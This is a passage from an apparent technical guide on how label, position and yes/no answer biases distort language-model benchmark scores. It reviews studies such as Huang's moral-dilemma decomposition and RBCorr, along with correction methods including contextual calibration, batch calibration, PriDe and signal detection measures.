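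Five examples without reasoning made the preference much stronger in some models. Qwen3-1.7B lost 56.9 points when the correct answers moved from A to B. The spread also varied by language. With reasoning and no examples, it was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese for GPT-5.2, and 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic for Qwen3-32B. The non-English samples were smaller, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

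The options always carried the labels A to D in order, so these spreads again combine label and position preferences. Each spread is also the difference between the best and worst of four positions, while a two-option test has only one gap. A model that avoids D may have no preference between A and B, so GPT-5.2's 3.6-point spread can't be used to estimate its gap on two-option questions.

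## Yes/no questions: separating the word, the printed order and the verdict

Unlike the labels A and B, "yes" and "no" have meanings of their own, which adds another possible source of bias. Suppose the question is "Is Priya the youngest of the three? Answer yes or no." A model that replies "no" rejects the statement that Priya is the youngest, but it also produces a particular word and picks the option printed last. A tendency to do any one of these would produce the same reply.

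### Why reversing the question isn't enough

The usual check is to ask about the other option too: "Is Omar the youngest of the three? Answer yes or no." A model that chooses consistently between Omar and Priya answers yes to one question and no to the other.

Suppose the model says no to both questions. Something other than the ages must be affecting its answers, but the tester can't tell what, because both times the model rejected the statement, produced the word "no" and chose the last option. Each possible cause would need a different fix. Printing "no or yes" in half of the prompts would balance out a preference for the last option, but not a habit of rejecting whatever statement the question contains.

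### Crossing the question with the printed order

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, designed prompts that separate these causes. The prompts use moral dilemmas in which weighing costs and benefits supports one course of action and a moral rule supports the other. The basic pair of prompts differs in one word, asking "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE" the cost-benefit action.

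Let p+ be the probability that the model endorses the action when "yes" means endorsing it, as in the approve question. Let p− be the probability that it endorses the action when "no" means endorsing it, as in the oppose question. Then

z = p+ + p− − 1

b = p+ − p−

The symmetric part, z, and the antisymmetric part, b, both range from −1 to 1. Here z estimates the model's stance on the action, and b is its bias toward the word "yes" (if positive) or "no" (if negative). This b is a difference between probabilities, whereas the b used earlier for position preference is in log odds.

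Suppose a model says "yes" to the approve question 30% of the time and to the oppose question 20% of the time. Then p+ is 0.30, and p− is 0.80 because the model says "no" to the oppose question 80% of the time. That makes z 0.10, a slight leaning toward the action, and b −0.50, a strong tendency to say "no". A quicker way to get b is to double the average share of "yes" answers, here 25%, and subtract 1, which again gives −0.50.

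Huang then asks the same pair with "no" printed before "yes". If b is −0.50 with "yes" first and −0.20 with "no" first, the two parts are

word = (−0.50 − 0.20)/2 = −0.35

position = (−0.50 + 0.20)/2 = −0.15

The word part stays the same when the order changes. The position part is negative because the model leans toward the last option. This lean adds to the pull toward "no" when "no" is printed last and works against it when "yes" is last. Huang calls the b from prompts with "yes" first the apparent bias, since an ordinary reversed-question check would find this value. It equals the sum of the two parts.

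The word part still combines the word "no" with the act of rejecting the statement. To separate them, Huang has the model answer with a neutral label, such as A for yes and B for no. The prompts vary the verb, which letter stands for yes and which answer is printed first, making eight versions. The affirmative answer is A in half of the versions, is printed first in half, and favors the action in half. If the model still answers in the affirmative 71% of the time, its preference for the affirmative verdict itself is 2 × 0.71 − 1 = +0.42. Huang calls this preference verdict attachment.

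### Obvious and hidden biases

The full experiment ran 1.35 million trials on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations with different reasoning settings. The main analysis uses 18 of the 20 dilemmas because the other two, about veterinary care, triggered refusals in some models. Huang sampled replies at a temperature of 1 and counted the answers, so the method doesn't need log probabilities.

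These are some of the results. Reasoning was off for every model except Gemini 3 Flash, which ran at its high reasoning setting. Positive numbers mean a pull toward "yes", the first option or the affirmative verdict.

| Model | Apparent bias | Word | Position | Affirmative verdict (A/B labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
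| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.02 |

Sonnet 4.5 has the largest apparent bias in the ordinary check, which only reverses the question. Its b of −0.91 means it answered yes only about 5% of the time, averaged over the approve and oppose questions. With neutral labels, its preference for either verdict was close to zero, so the bias came from the word and the position. Luna looks almost unbiased in the ordinary check, but it has the largest verdict attachment of all 23 configurations.

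The evidence for both models has problems. Many of Sonnet 4.5's replies had no readable answer, so only 43% of its planned yes/no comparisons were complete, and its result with A and B is based on 11 dilemmas. The direction of such a large bias is probably correct, but the exact split is less certain.

Luna's numbers are harder to explain. Saying "yes" also gives the affirmative verdict, so a general attachment to that verdict of +0.42 should also appear in the word part, but that part was −0.03. A pull toward the word "no" could cancel it out, but Luna leaned toward "I do" when the labels were "I do" and "I do not", so there is little sign of a general pull toward negative words.

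The attachment seems more likely to depend on the form of the prompt, and a further experiment by Huang supports this. Huang rewrote the whole question so that "yes" favoured the other course of action, instead of changing "approve" to "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which was no longer clearly different from zero, while the word part went from −0.03 to −0.29. Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias barely changed, from −0.91 to −0.96. Rewriting the question is also closer to what a tester would do with Omar and Priya, so +0.42 is a poor guide to what Luna would do on a factual test.

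As with position preference, a strong pull can still give a small b if the model already strongly favors one verdict. Huang therefore compared the biases with a separate measure of stance, from prompts that asked the models to rate each action's acceptability on a numerical scale. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still had an apparent bias of only +0.01, which is fairly good evidence that the wording didn't affect its answers much. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, so its small bias is much weaker evidence of this.

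### What reasoning changed

Reasoning reduced the most obvious biases. Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.22 with a budget of 8,000 reasoning tokens, and Opus 5's shrank from −0.32 to −0.04 at maximum effort. But reasoning didn't always reduce every part of the bias. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum effort cut the position part from −0.13 to −0.02 but left the word part at about −0.15.

Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 with no reasoning to +0.32 at low effort and +0.22 at high effort. An ordinary check would not show this change, because Luna's apparent bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at all three settings. GPT-5.4 mini's apparent bias rose from +0.01 with no reasoning to +0.19 at low effort, then fell to +0.11 at high effort.

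At low effort, Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens on 99% of calls, and Luna used none on about 60%. A tester comparing effort settings should therefore report how many reasoning tokens the model used.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

Huang also removed the answer words altogether. The model read the dilemma and wrote in its own words what it would do. A second model then recorded which course of action the first had chosen, if any, which didn't require judging the dilemma.

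The experiment collected 23,035 free answers from 21 configurations, and models from two families transcribed them. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of the answers. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored. In every disagreement, one model recorded a decision and the other recorded none.

The stances from free answers also correlated with those from the acceptability ratings and those from the balanced two-option prompts, with a median correlation of 0.87 across configurations in both cases. Averaging over opposite forms therefore seems to recover much of what a model would say freely, even when its answer to a single yes/no question is unreliable. The correlations are evidence that the measures agree about the model's stance, but they don't test whether that stance is right.

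### Do models lean toward "no" or toward agreement?

People answering surveys tend to agree with statements whatever their content, which is called acquiescence bias. Braun (*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, 2025) tested whether five models do the same on questions about legal documents in English, German and Polish. A neutral version asked the model to choose between two descriptions, such as "Valid" and "Void" for a clause. Other versions asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether it disagreed. A fifth version used the wording "Don't you agree".

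In English, the plain yes/no version raised the number of answers equivalent to the second option by 31% to 203%. Braun concluded that the models favoured the word "no", whether it meant agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

The published counts don't support the part of that conclusion about the disagree question. Braun compared its "no" answers with choices of the second option in the neutral version. But saying no to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" corresponds to "Valid", the first option. It is better to compare the agree and disagree questions with each other, since a consistent model says yes to exactly one of them. These are the percentages for the 3,394 English questions:

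| Model | First option, neutral version | Yes, plain question | Yes, agree | Yes, disagree | Average of agree and disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.9 | 59.0 | 67.1 | 59.0 | 63.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.7 | 38.5 | 41.7 | 78.4 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.9 | 70.7 | 75.3 | 52.7 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.1 | 37.2 | 38.0 | 92.1 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 62.7 | 36.8 | 41.8 | 56.5 | 49.1 |

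A consistent model would have 50% in the last column. Four of the five models are at 60% or more, so they leaned toward "yes" on this pair of questions. Some of the "yes" answers may come from misreading the awkward disagree question.

The drop from the neutral version to the plain question fits a pull toward "no". But the neutral version always listed the same option first, so a preference for the first-listed option would cause the same drop. Braun's data show that phrasing changes the answers, but they don't establish a general pull toward "no".

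A set of questions with known answers, half yes and half no, gives a cleaner measurement. In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (2025), Bhatt and Ivanova tested 16 open-weight models from four families on two such sets. One contains questions about properties of things, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun. The other gives a sentence of context before each question. For example, the model reads "Chao is making Yan's job easier" and is asked whether Chao is helping Yan.

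With no instructions or examples, all four model families were biased toward "yes" on the first set, but three were biased toward "no" on the second. Adding an instruction and two worked examples reduced the bias in every family except MPT, which had the smallest models. Instruction-trained versions were less biased on average than their base versions.

In *RBCorr*, the same researchers (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) tested 12 newer models on four balanced sets and found a moderate lean toward "no" in every model. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to 91% of the questions on one reading test. If half of the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no", a model that does this can't score above 59%, and Llama scored 59.0%. Its less common answer must therefore have been right nearly every time, so the model was probably getting more from the text than its score suggests.

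These results don't contradict earlier reports of a bias toward "yes". In the grammar test, text-davinci-003 answered "yes" to most of the ungrammatical sentences. Bhatt and Ivanova note that Schoenegger and colleagues also found a yes bias in forecasts by groups of models. If the same model can lean toward "yes" on one set of questions and "no" on another, we should expect studies with different models, questions and prompts to disagree about the direction of the bias.

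In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) asked four models the same questions in yes/no form and as a choice between two written-out options. The yes/no form generally produced more negative answers, especially when the model had earlier shown that it didn't know the answer. Listing "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" as options usually reduced this negative bias in three of the four models, which suggests that having to produce the word "No" was part of the cause.

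Song and colleagues found that written reasoning usually made the extra lean toward "No" larger, unlike in Huang's results for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 5. They used older models and measured something different, the lean in yes/no form minus the lean with written-out options. Even so, a tester can't assume that reasoning will remove a yes/no bias.

### When the questions have correct answers

Huang's study shows how the form of an answer changes a model's choices, but moral dilemmas have no answer key, so the study can't measure how many correct answers a model loses to this effect. Dilemmas are also designed to have closely balanced options, so the same effect should change fewer answers on an easy factual test.

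The formulas carry over directly. Suppose a tester asks about both options of every question, so "yes" is correct in one prompt and "no" in the other. Let Y be the accuracy when "yes" is correct and N the accuracy when "no" is correct. For the correct option, p+ is Y and p− is N, so

b = Y − N

z = Y + N − 1

The pull toward "yes" is now the difference between the two accuracies. If a is their average, z is 2a − 1. This is the same expression as in the know-or-guess formula, and it has the same limits as a measure of knowledge.

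*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* uses the same gap on logic questions, such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. GPT-5.4 mini was right on 46% of questions where "yes" was correct and 80% where "no" was correct, so b was −0.34, but its apparent bias without reasoning on Huang's dilemmas was +0.01. Sonnet 4.6 leaned toward "yes" by 0.10 on the logic questions and toward "no" by 0.27 on the dilemmas. A model's bias on one test therefore doesn't reliably predict its bias on another.

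The logic benchmark also reports the lower of each model's two accuracies, one on questions where "yes" is correct and one on questions where "no" is correct. This exposes models that nearly always give the same answer. Qwen3 0.6B scored 54.8% overall, but it was right on only 9.5% of the questions where "no" was correct. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50% on both kinds of question.

The wording of the reversed question also matters, because "Is it not correct that...?" can sound like a request for agreement. Sonnet 4.6 was right 78.5% of the time when the negated questions used "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 17.5% of the time when they used "not correct" or "not valid". Its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. Asking about the other option, as in "Is Omar the youngest of the three?", avoids the negation.

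A yes/no test needs at least two prompts per question, one about each option. If the instruction prints "yes or no", reversing that order too makes four prompts. The eight versions with neutral labels are worth running only if the tester needs to know whether the model favours the affirmative verdict. If the tester only wants to know whether the model picks Omar or Priya, a labelled pair is simpler, because it has no statement to affirm or reject and no "yes" or "no" to prefer. The tester then only has to deal with preferences for a label or a position.

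## Correcting a score for position and label preferences

A tester who finds a preference can change how the answers count towards the score, or estimate the preference from log probabilities and subtract it. These methods give different scores for the same model, and some can make the score less accurate.

### Averaging over both orders

The simplest remedy is to ask every question in both orders and compute accuracy over all the prompts. In the invented test, this gives (180 + 120)/400, or 75%. The preference for A helps the model in one order and hurts it in the other. The method needs only the text of the reply, so it works with any model, but it doubles the number of prompts.

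Averaging removes the effect of an uneven answer key, but each of the 80 questions with inconsistent answers simply gets half a mark.

In *SCOPE* (2025), Jeong, Kim and Whangbo send a model many prompts without any content, record which positions it picks, and then put the correct answers mostly in the positions it picks least. In a preliminary experiment, moving the correct answers to Claude 3 Haiku's least favoured positions lowered its MMLU score from 67.0% to 53.3%. This method stops a model from gaining by luck, but penalises it for its preference instead. If the invented model chose A on 65% of contentless prompts, the method would make A correct on only 35% of questions, and the expected score would be 70.5%. The score is easier to interpret when A and B are correct equally often.

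### Counting only questions that are right in both orders

A stricter rule gives a mark only if the model is right in both orders. The invented model then scores 110/200, or 55%. (Dropping the inconsistent questions is a different step, because it changes which questions are on the test.)

People often compare such a score with 50% or with 25%, but the right baseline depends on how the model behaves when it doesn't know the answer:

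| How a program answers | Average over both orders | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| flips a coin for every prompt | 50% | 25% |
| always answers A | 50% | 0% |
| picks one option per question at random and keeps to it | 50% | 50% |

The coin-flipper has to guess right in both orders, so its score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The program that always answers A is wrong in one of the two orders on every question. The last program might, for example, choose the name that comes first in the alphabet, which is arbitrary but doesn't depend on where the name appears.

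So 55% could be much better than guessing or barely better. The number of questions the model gets wrong in both orders helps to tell which. When a model picks an answer arbitrarily but keeps it in both orders, it should be wrong about as often as it is right. The invented model is wrong in both orders on only 10 questions, so this kind of luck probably explains about 10 of its 110 successes. Subtracting them leaves 100 of 200 questions, or 50%. The know-or-guess formula 2a − 1 also gives 50% for an accuracy of 75%. The two calculations always agree because questions with one right and one wrong answer cancel out.

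The strict rule is useful when someone will rely on individual answers, because it excludes every answer that depended on the order of the options. It is less suitable for estimating what a model knows, because a model with a strong preference gets no credit for a question where its evidence was good but not quite strong enough to overcome the preference.

### Separating sensitivity from bias

Signal detection theory offers a way to estimate how accurate the model would be without the preference, using only its choices. Psychologists developed it for experiments in which people decide whether a faint signal was present. A cautious person and an eager one may hear equally well but say "yes" at very different rates. The theory therefore uses separate numbers for how well a person can tell the cases apart (sensitivity) and how readily they give a certain response (the criterion, a measure of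 bias).

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why one accuracy figure isn't enough. On a test of whether a model should call a tool, Gemma 2 9B had an accuracy of 65% and Phi-3.5 Mini 64%, averaged across the cases where a call was right and the cases where it was wrong. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it most of the time. The two models distinguished the cases about equally well but needed opposite corrections.

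For a labelled two-option test, treat "A" as the response. The hit rate H is the share of prompts where A is correct and the model chooses A. The false-alarm rate F is the share where B is correct and the model still chooses A. The standard formulas are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where d′ is the sensitivity and c is the criterion. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For example, 90% of a normal distribution lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so z(0.9) is 1.28.

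The invented model has an H of 0.90 and an F of 0.40, so

d′ = 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53

c = −½ (1.28 − 0.25) = −0.51

A model with no preference would have a c of zero. The negative value here means that this model chooses A too readily. If c were zero and the sensitivity, d′, stayed the same, the model would be equally accurate on both kinds of prompt. Its accuracy would be 77.9%, the share of a normal distribution below d′/2, which here is 0.77 standard deviations above the mean.

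On this estimate, the preference for A lowered the model's accuracy by about 3 points, to 75%. This drop is much smaller than the 30-point gap between the two accuracies because the preference also added correct answers when A was right, and these made up for most of the losses.

The function z has no finite value at 0% or 100%. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which uses the same formulas to study refusals, applies the usual log-linear correction, adding 0.5 to every count and 1 to every total. So 200 right out of 200 becomes 200.5/201, and z is 2.81.

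### What the 77.9% assumes

The calculation assumes that the model's evidence for A follows one normal distribution when A is correct and another with the same spread when B is correct. This equal-variance assumption can fail for language models. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the log probabilities of three models' right and wrong answers to factual questions. A slope of 1 would have indicated equal spread, but the slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions and as low as 0.52 in some.

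Cacioli compared right answers with wrong ones, rather than prompts where A is correct with prompts where B is. Swapped pairs make equal spread more plausible because the evidence that favours A in one order favours B in the other. The two distributions then have the same spread if the preference is unrelated to the amount of evidence, though they still may not be normal.

Testers who avoid the formula still make assumptions, though. Macmillan and Creelman (1996), in *Triangles in ROC space*, examined measures that researchers had adopted because they seemed to require no assumptions about distributions, and showed that they did require them. Even average accuracy, when used as a measure of sensitivity, stays constant as the criterion moves only if the evidence has a rectangular distribution, which is flat with sharp edges.

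A tester can see how much the choice of distribution matters by repeating the calculation with different ones. For the invented model, the unbiased accuracy is 75.0% with a rectangular distribution, 77.9% with the normal and 78.6% with the logistic, which has a similar bell shape to the normal but heavier tails. The choice hardly matters here, but it would matter more for a model with a stronger preference, because the tester would have to extrapolate further from the observed results.

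The criterion also doesn't explain the preference. Dong and colleagues point out that it combines every bias in the response, including a preference for one answer word. They asked yes/no questions in reversed wordings to separate reluctance to act from a preference for "No". In four of the 16 models they tested this way, the preference for "No" accounted for nearly all of the apparent reluctance.

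### Two-alternative accuracy and the ROC curve

With log probabilities, a tester can measure sensitivity without assuming a normal distribution. The tester tries every cut-off for the log odds of A, not just zero, and plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate to get a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If a preference for A is the same on every prompt, it changes the model's position on the curve but not the curve itself.

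According to Macmillan and Creelman, Green showed in 1964 that the area under this curve for yes/no judgements equals the accuracy of an unbiased observer who sees both alternatives and has to pick one. The result holds whatever the shape of the distributions.

*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explained the same result for medical images and credited it to Green and Swets. It used one reader's ratings, on a five-point scale, of 51 abnormal and 58 normal brain scans. Pairing every abnormal scan with every normal one makes 2,958 pairs. The reader rated the abnormal scan higher in 89.3% of them, counting ties as half, and the area under the curve was also 89.3%.

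For a yes/no test, the area is therefore the chance that a random true statement gets a higher probability of "Yes" than a random false one. It predicts how well the model would do if the tester asked about both options and chose the one with the higher probability of "Yes". The prediction can be too low when the two statements belong to the same question, because comparing them removes the effect of whatever they have in common. In the grammar research, matched sentences were easier to rank than unrelated ones for the same reason.

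The area isn't comparable with accuracy on single prompts. A d′ of 1.53 corresponds to an area of about 86% but an unbiased accuracy of 77.9%. The area is higher because each comparison uses the evidence from two prompts. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tests whether models can recognise AI-written text, computes d′ from the area. It also checks that swapping the two answer options shifts the bias but not the sensitivity, which is sensible for any test that uses these measures.

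### Contextual calibration

The remaining methods change the model's choices by subtracting an estimate of its preference. Researchers call this calibration, though it has a different aim from making a model's confidence match its accuracy. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, proposed estimating the preference with an input that has no content:

1. Keep the prompt as it is, including any worked examples, but replace the test question with "N/A".
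2. Read the probabilities of the two labels and rescale them to add up to 1.
3. For each real question, divide each label's probability by its probability from step 2.
4. Choose the label with the larger result.

In the paper's example, the prompt contained two film reviews labelled "Negative" and "Positive", and GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Suppose the model gives a real review 0.58 for "Positive" and 0.42 for "Negative". Dividing each probability by the one "N/A" received for the same label gives 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for "Positive" and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for "Negative", so the corrected answer is "Negative". The correction moves the cut-off for a positive answer from 50% to 61.8%.

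Moving the cut-off can improve accuracy a lot. For another prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that a cut-off of 68% worked best, with 94% accuracy. Their method raised GPT-3's accuracy by up to 30 points, with no labelled questions beyond the examples in the prompt.

The method can fail because "N/A" may not be free of content in every prompt. In one experiment on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input and 79.4% with "the man." Averaging over three empty inputs gave 79.0%. The problem is worse when the prompt has two texts to compare. When Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, tried the method on a test that asks whether a sentence answers a question, the smaller PaLM 2 model's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.9%. With "N/A" in both places, the two texts match, so the model reasonably favours the label meaning that the sentence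 answers the question, and the method subtracts that preference as if it were a bias.

### Batch calibration

Zhou and colleagues estimate the preference from the real questions instead:

1. Run the model on a batch of questions. The tester doesn't need the correct answers.
2. Average the log probability of each label over the batch.
3. Subtract each label's average from its log probability on every question.
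4. Choose the label with the higher result.

The tester needs no extra prompts and can update the averages as more questions come in. About ten questions were enough for good results. Over 13 tests, the smaller PaLM 2 model averaged 66.2% without correction, 62.4% with contextual calibration and 74.4% with batch calibration. The larger model averaged 75.2%, 77.8% and 81.1%, respectively.

However, the average log probabilities contain evidence as well as preference. The evidence cancels out only if A and B are correct about equally often and the evidence is about equally strong on both sides. Suppose a model's preference adds 0.69 to the log odds for A, and its evidence for the correct answer is 1.00 on every question. With a balanced key, the average log odds for A are 0.69, and subtracting them removes exactly the preference. If A is correct on 80% of questions, the average is

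0.8 × (1.00 + 0.69) + 0.2 × (−1.00 + 0.69) = 1.29

Subtracting 1.29 removes the 0.69 preference but also 0.60 of evidence, so the corrected model now leans towards B. On a new question where A is correct and the evidence is only 0.50, the corrected log odds would be 0.50 + 0.69 − 1.29, or −0.10, and the model would choose B, whereas without the correction it would have correctly chosen A.

Running both orders of every question prevents this, since A is then correct in exactly half of the prompts.

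### PriDe

Zheng and colleagues, who compared label and position preferences in 20 models, also proposed a correction called PriDe. It estimates the preference by swapping options, on only a small part of the test:

1. Pick a small random sample of questions, such as 5%, and ask them with the options in different orders. Two orders are enough for a two-option question.
2. For each sampled question, average each label's log probability over the orders and turn the averages back into probabilities. These are the model's prior for the labels on that question.
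3. Average the priors over the sample.
4. Ask each remaining question once and divide the label probabilities by the average prior.

The sampled questions have already run in every order, so Zheng and colleagues answer those by averaging each option's probability over the orders.

In the question about Lena, Omar and Priya, A had a rescaled probability of 0.33 when it stood for Omar and 0.89 when it stood for Priya. B had 0.67 when it stood for Priya and 0.11 when it stood for Omar. Averaging the logarithms for each letter and converting back to probabilities gives a prior of 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B. Dividing the original probabilities by this prior gives 0.33/0.67 = 0.50 for Omar and 0.67/0.33 = 2.00 for Priya. Priya's corrected probability is 2.00/2.50, or 0.80. With two options, this is the same calculation as taking half the sum of the log odds to find b.

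On the invented test, a 5% sample means asking ten questions in both orders and 190 in one, which takes 210 prompts instead of 400. PriDe doesn't need an answer key, and swapping the options in each sampled question balances the evidence between A and B. But like any single value of b, an average prior can't account for the ten questions the model gets right only when B is correct.

Zheng and colleagues found that the estimated priors were stable for samples of 2% to 20% of a test. Most of the answers that changed were ones the model had given with low confidence. PriDe usually raised accuracy, though they say they designed it to reduce the preference, not to improve scores. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose probabilities weren't available, they sampled 100 answers per prompt and used the frequencies, which removes most of the reduction in computation.

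### RBCorr and a comparison of methods

In RBCorr, Bhatt and Ivanova make one main change to batch calibration. They use the answer key to make sure that the questions behind the estimate are balanced:

1. Record the log probability of each label on every question, adding up the forms with and without a leading space.
2. Draw about 100 questions at random, with equal numbers for each correct answer.
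3. Average each label's log probability over those questions.
4. Subtract the averages from the log probabilities on all the other questions, and choose the higher label.

The calibration questions don't count towards the score. Bhatt and Ivanova tried sets of 20 to 1,000 questions and found that sets larger than 100 added little. But 100 questions would be half of the invented test.

They compared three corrections on the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. These are some of the results, with the changes in percentage points:

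| Test | Version | Uncorrected accuracy | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI reading questions, yes/no | base | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| bAbI reading questions, yes/no | instruction-trained | 86.6% | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| Arithmetic, yes/no | base | 74.2% | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| Arithmetic, yes/no | instruction-trained | 78.8% | +3.2 | +5.2 | +5.8 |
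| MMLU social sciences, four options | base | 69.7% | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| MMLU social sciences, four options | instruction-trained | 72.6% | −1.0 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

The base model, which had given nearly all the bAbI questions the same answer, gained by far the most from the correction and reached 87.9%. The instruction-trained version's lead shrank from 28 points to less than one, so most of the apparent difference in reading ability came from how the two versions used the words "yes" and "no".

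Contextual calibration lowered the base model's accuracy by 9.5 to 14 points on all four groups of MMLU subjects. It also made the model's choices much more uneven, so it added a bias. The instruction-trained version lost less than 2 points. Batch calibration and RBCorr barely changed the MMLU scores of either version, probably because there was little preference to remove.

Batch calibration and RBCorr gave similar accuracy throughout, which makes sense because these tests were already balanced. Balancing the calibration set should matter more when the answer key is uneven.

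### Whether a correction carries over

Bhatt and Ivanova tested whether a model's preference can be estimated once and reused. They took the correction from one combination of model, test and prompt and applied it after changing one of the three. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias.

| What changed | Transfers tried | Successful |
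|---|---|---|
| model, within the same family | 1,008 | 10.4% |
| prompt format | 624 | 10.4% |
| test, with the same type of question | 912 | 21.9% |

On average, a correction from another model left accuracy unchanged and slightly increased the bias. The 80% rule is strict, and it is noisy when the original gain was small. Even so, a tester shouldn't use a correction from a different model or prompt.

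Zheng and colleagues were more optimistic about reusing an estimate on new questions. They estimated priors on one group of subjects and applied them to another, and found that the correction still reduced the preference reasonably well, with a slight loss of accuracy when the subjects were very different. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Zheng and colleagues kept the model and the prompt format fixed and didn't require 80% of the benefit to survive. They also recommend estimating the priors again when the questions change, which takes so little work that there is rarely a good reason to reuse an old estimate.

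### The cases for and against correcting

The argument for correction is that a preference can hide what a model knows. The base Llama model must have extracted the right information from the bAbI passages, because subtracting two constants from its log probabilities couldn't otherwise have produced 88% accuracy on a balanced test. The 59.0% alone would suggest that the model understood little of what it read. Bhatt and Ivanova add that a correction is informative even when accuracy doesn't change, since it rules out a simple label preference as the reason for a low score.

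One objection is that the corrected score describes a system that nobody uses. A person who asks the base model a yes/no question gets the uncorrected answer, which on that test is wrong about 40% of the time. A developer could build the correction into a product, as Bhatt and Ivanova suggest, which would make the corrected score the relevant one. But for most products, developers don't have a balanced set of questions to calibrate on.

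Corrections can also fail without any obvious sign. Batch calibration needs a roughly balanced answer key, contextual calibration needs a truly empty input, and all four methods assume that the preference is constant across questions. The tester should choose the correction before the run, like the rest of the set-up, and should check that accuracy when A is correct and accuracy when B is correct have moved closer together. If only overall accuracy has risen, the correction may be doing something other than removing a preference.

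### Which score to report

The right score depends on what the tester wants to claim. To predict how a model will behave when people give it two options, the tester should report the accuracy of the model's uncorrected choices, averaged over both orders, along with the accuracy for each correct label. Correcting the choices would make this prediction worse. If anyone will act on single answers, the tester should also report the share of questions the model answers correctly in both orders.

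A claim about what a model can work out requires both the uncorrected and the corrected score. A large gap between them is a finding, and means the low score mostly reflects how the model answers. If the scores are close, the tester can report the uncorrected one and mention that correction made little difference.

If some models in a comparison don't provide log probabilities, the tester can still average over both orders or use the signal detection estimate for all of them. If a correction changes which model ranks first, the tester should report the rankings with and without it.

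For the invented test, a good report would give 75% as the main score, along with the scores of 90% when A is correct and 60% when B is correct, and the 55% of questions the model answers correctly in both orders. It could add that the model would score about 78% without its preference for A, if the equal-variance assumption holds. The corrected score shouldn't appear alone, because a reader who repeats the test will get 75%.

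## Choosing and filtering the questions

Every score for the invented test so far has counted all 200 questions. Many testers drop some, before or after the run, and this can change accuracy by many points while the model stays the same. These are the common filters:

| Questions the tester drops | Reason | Usual effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| no readable reply | there is nothing to grade | up, most for models that avoid hard questions |
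| inconsistent answers | the order of the options decided the answer | up for any model above 50% |
| answers longer than one token | the method reads only one token | unclear, and different for each tokenizer |
| disputed answer key | the marking may be wrong | up, most for strong models |
| a reference model fails them | they may be broken or too hard | up |
| a weak model solves them | they may be too easy or contain a shortcut | down |

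The one-token filter is needed only when the answer is a content word, such as "Priya", rather than a label such as A or B. Common words are more likely to be single tokens, so the remaining questions will lean towards familiar names and things. The filter also removes different questions for models with different tokenizers.

### Dropping inconsistent answers

The model in the invented test gave inconsistent answers to 80 questions. A tester might decide that an answer that depends on the order of the options isn't really an answer, and drop all 80. The model is right on 110 of the remaining 120 questions, so its accuracy rises from 75% to 91.7% even though its answers haven't changed.

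Each inconsistent question has one right answer and one wrong one, so the 80 questions score exactly 50% as a group. Removing them pushes the average further from 50%. The model's new lead over 50% equals its old lead divided by the share of questions kept, which here is 25 / 0.6 = 41.7 points.

A model therefore gains more from this filter if more of its answers depend on the order. Suppose a second model is right in both orders on 130 questions, wrong in both on 20 and inconsistent on 50. It beats the first model on the full test, by 77.5% to 75%. After the filter it scores 130/150, or 86.7%, which is 5 points below the first model. The two models are also scored on different sets of questions, because the filter is applied to each model separately.

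The 91.7% measures only how often the model is right when it picks the same option in both orders. That could be useful to someone who plans to ask every question both ways and ignore the answers that change. They would also need to know that the model gives a usable answer only 60% of the time.

### Keeping only the questions a model knows

Some experiments need questions the model can already answer, for example to test whether misleading text makes it switch from the correct answer to the wrong one. A simple way to find them is to run the test once and keep the questions the model got right.

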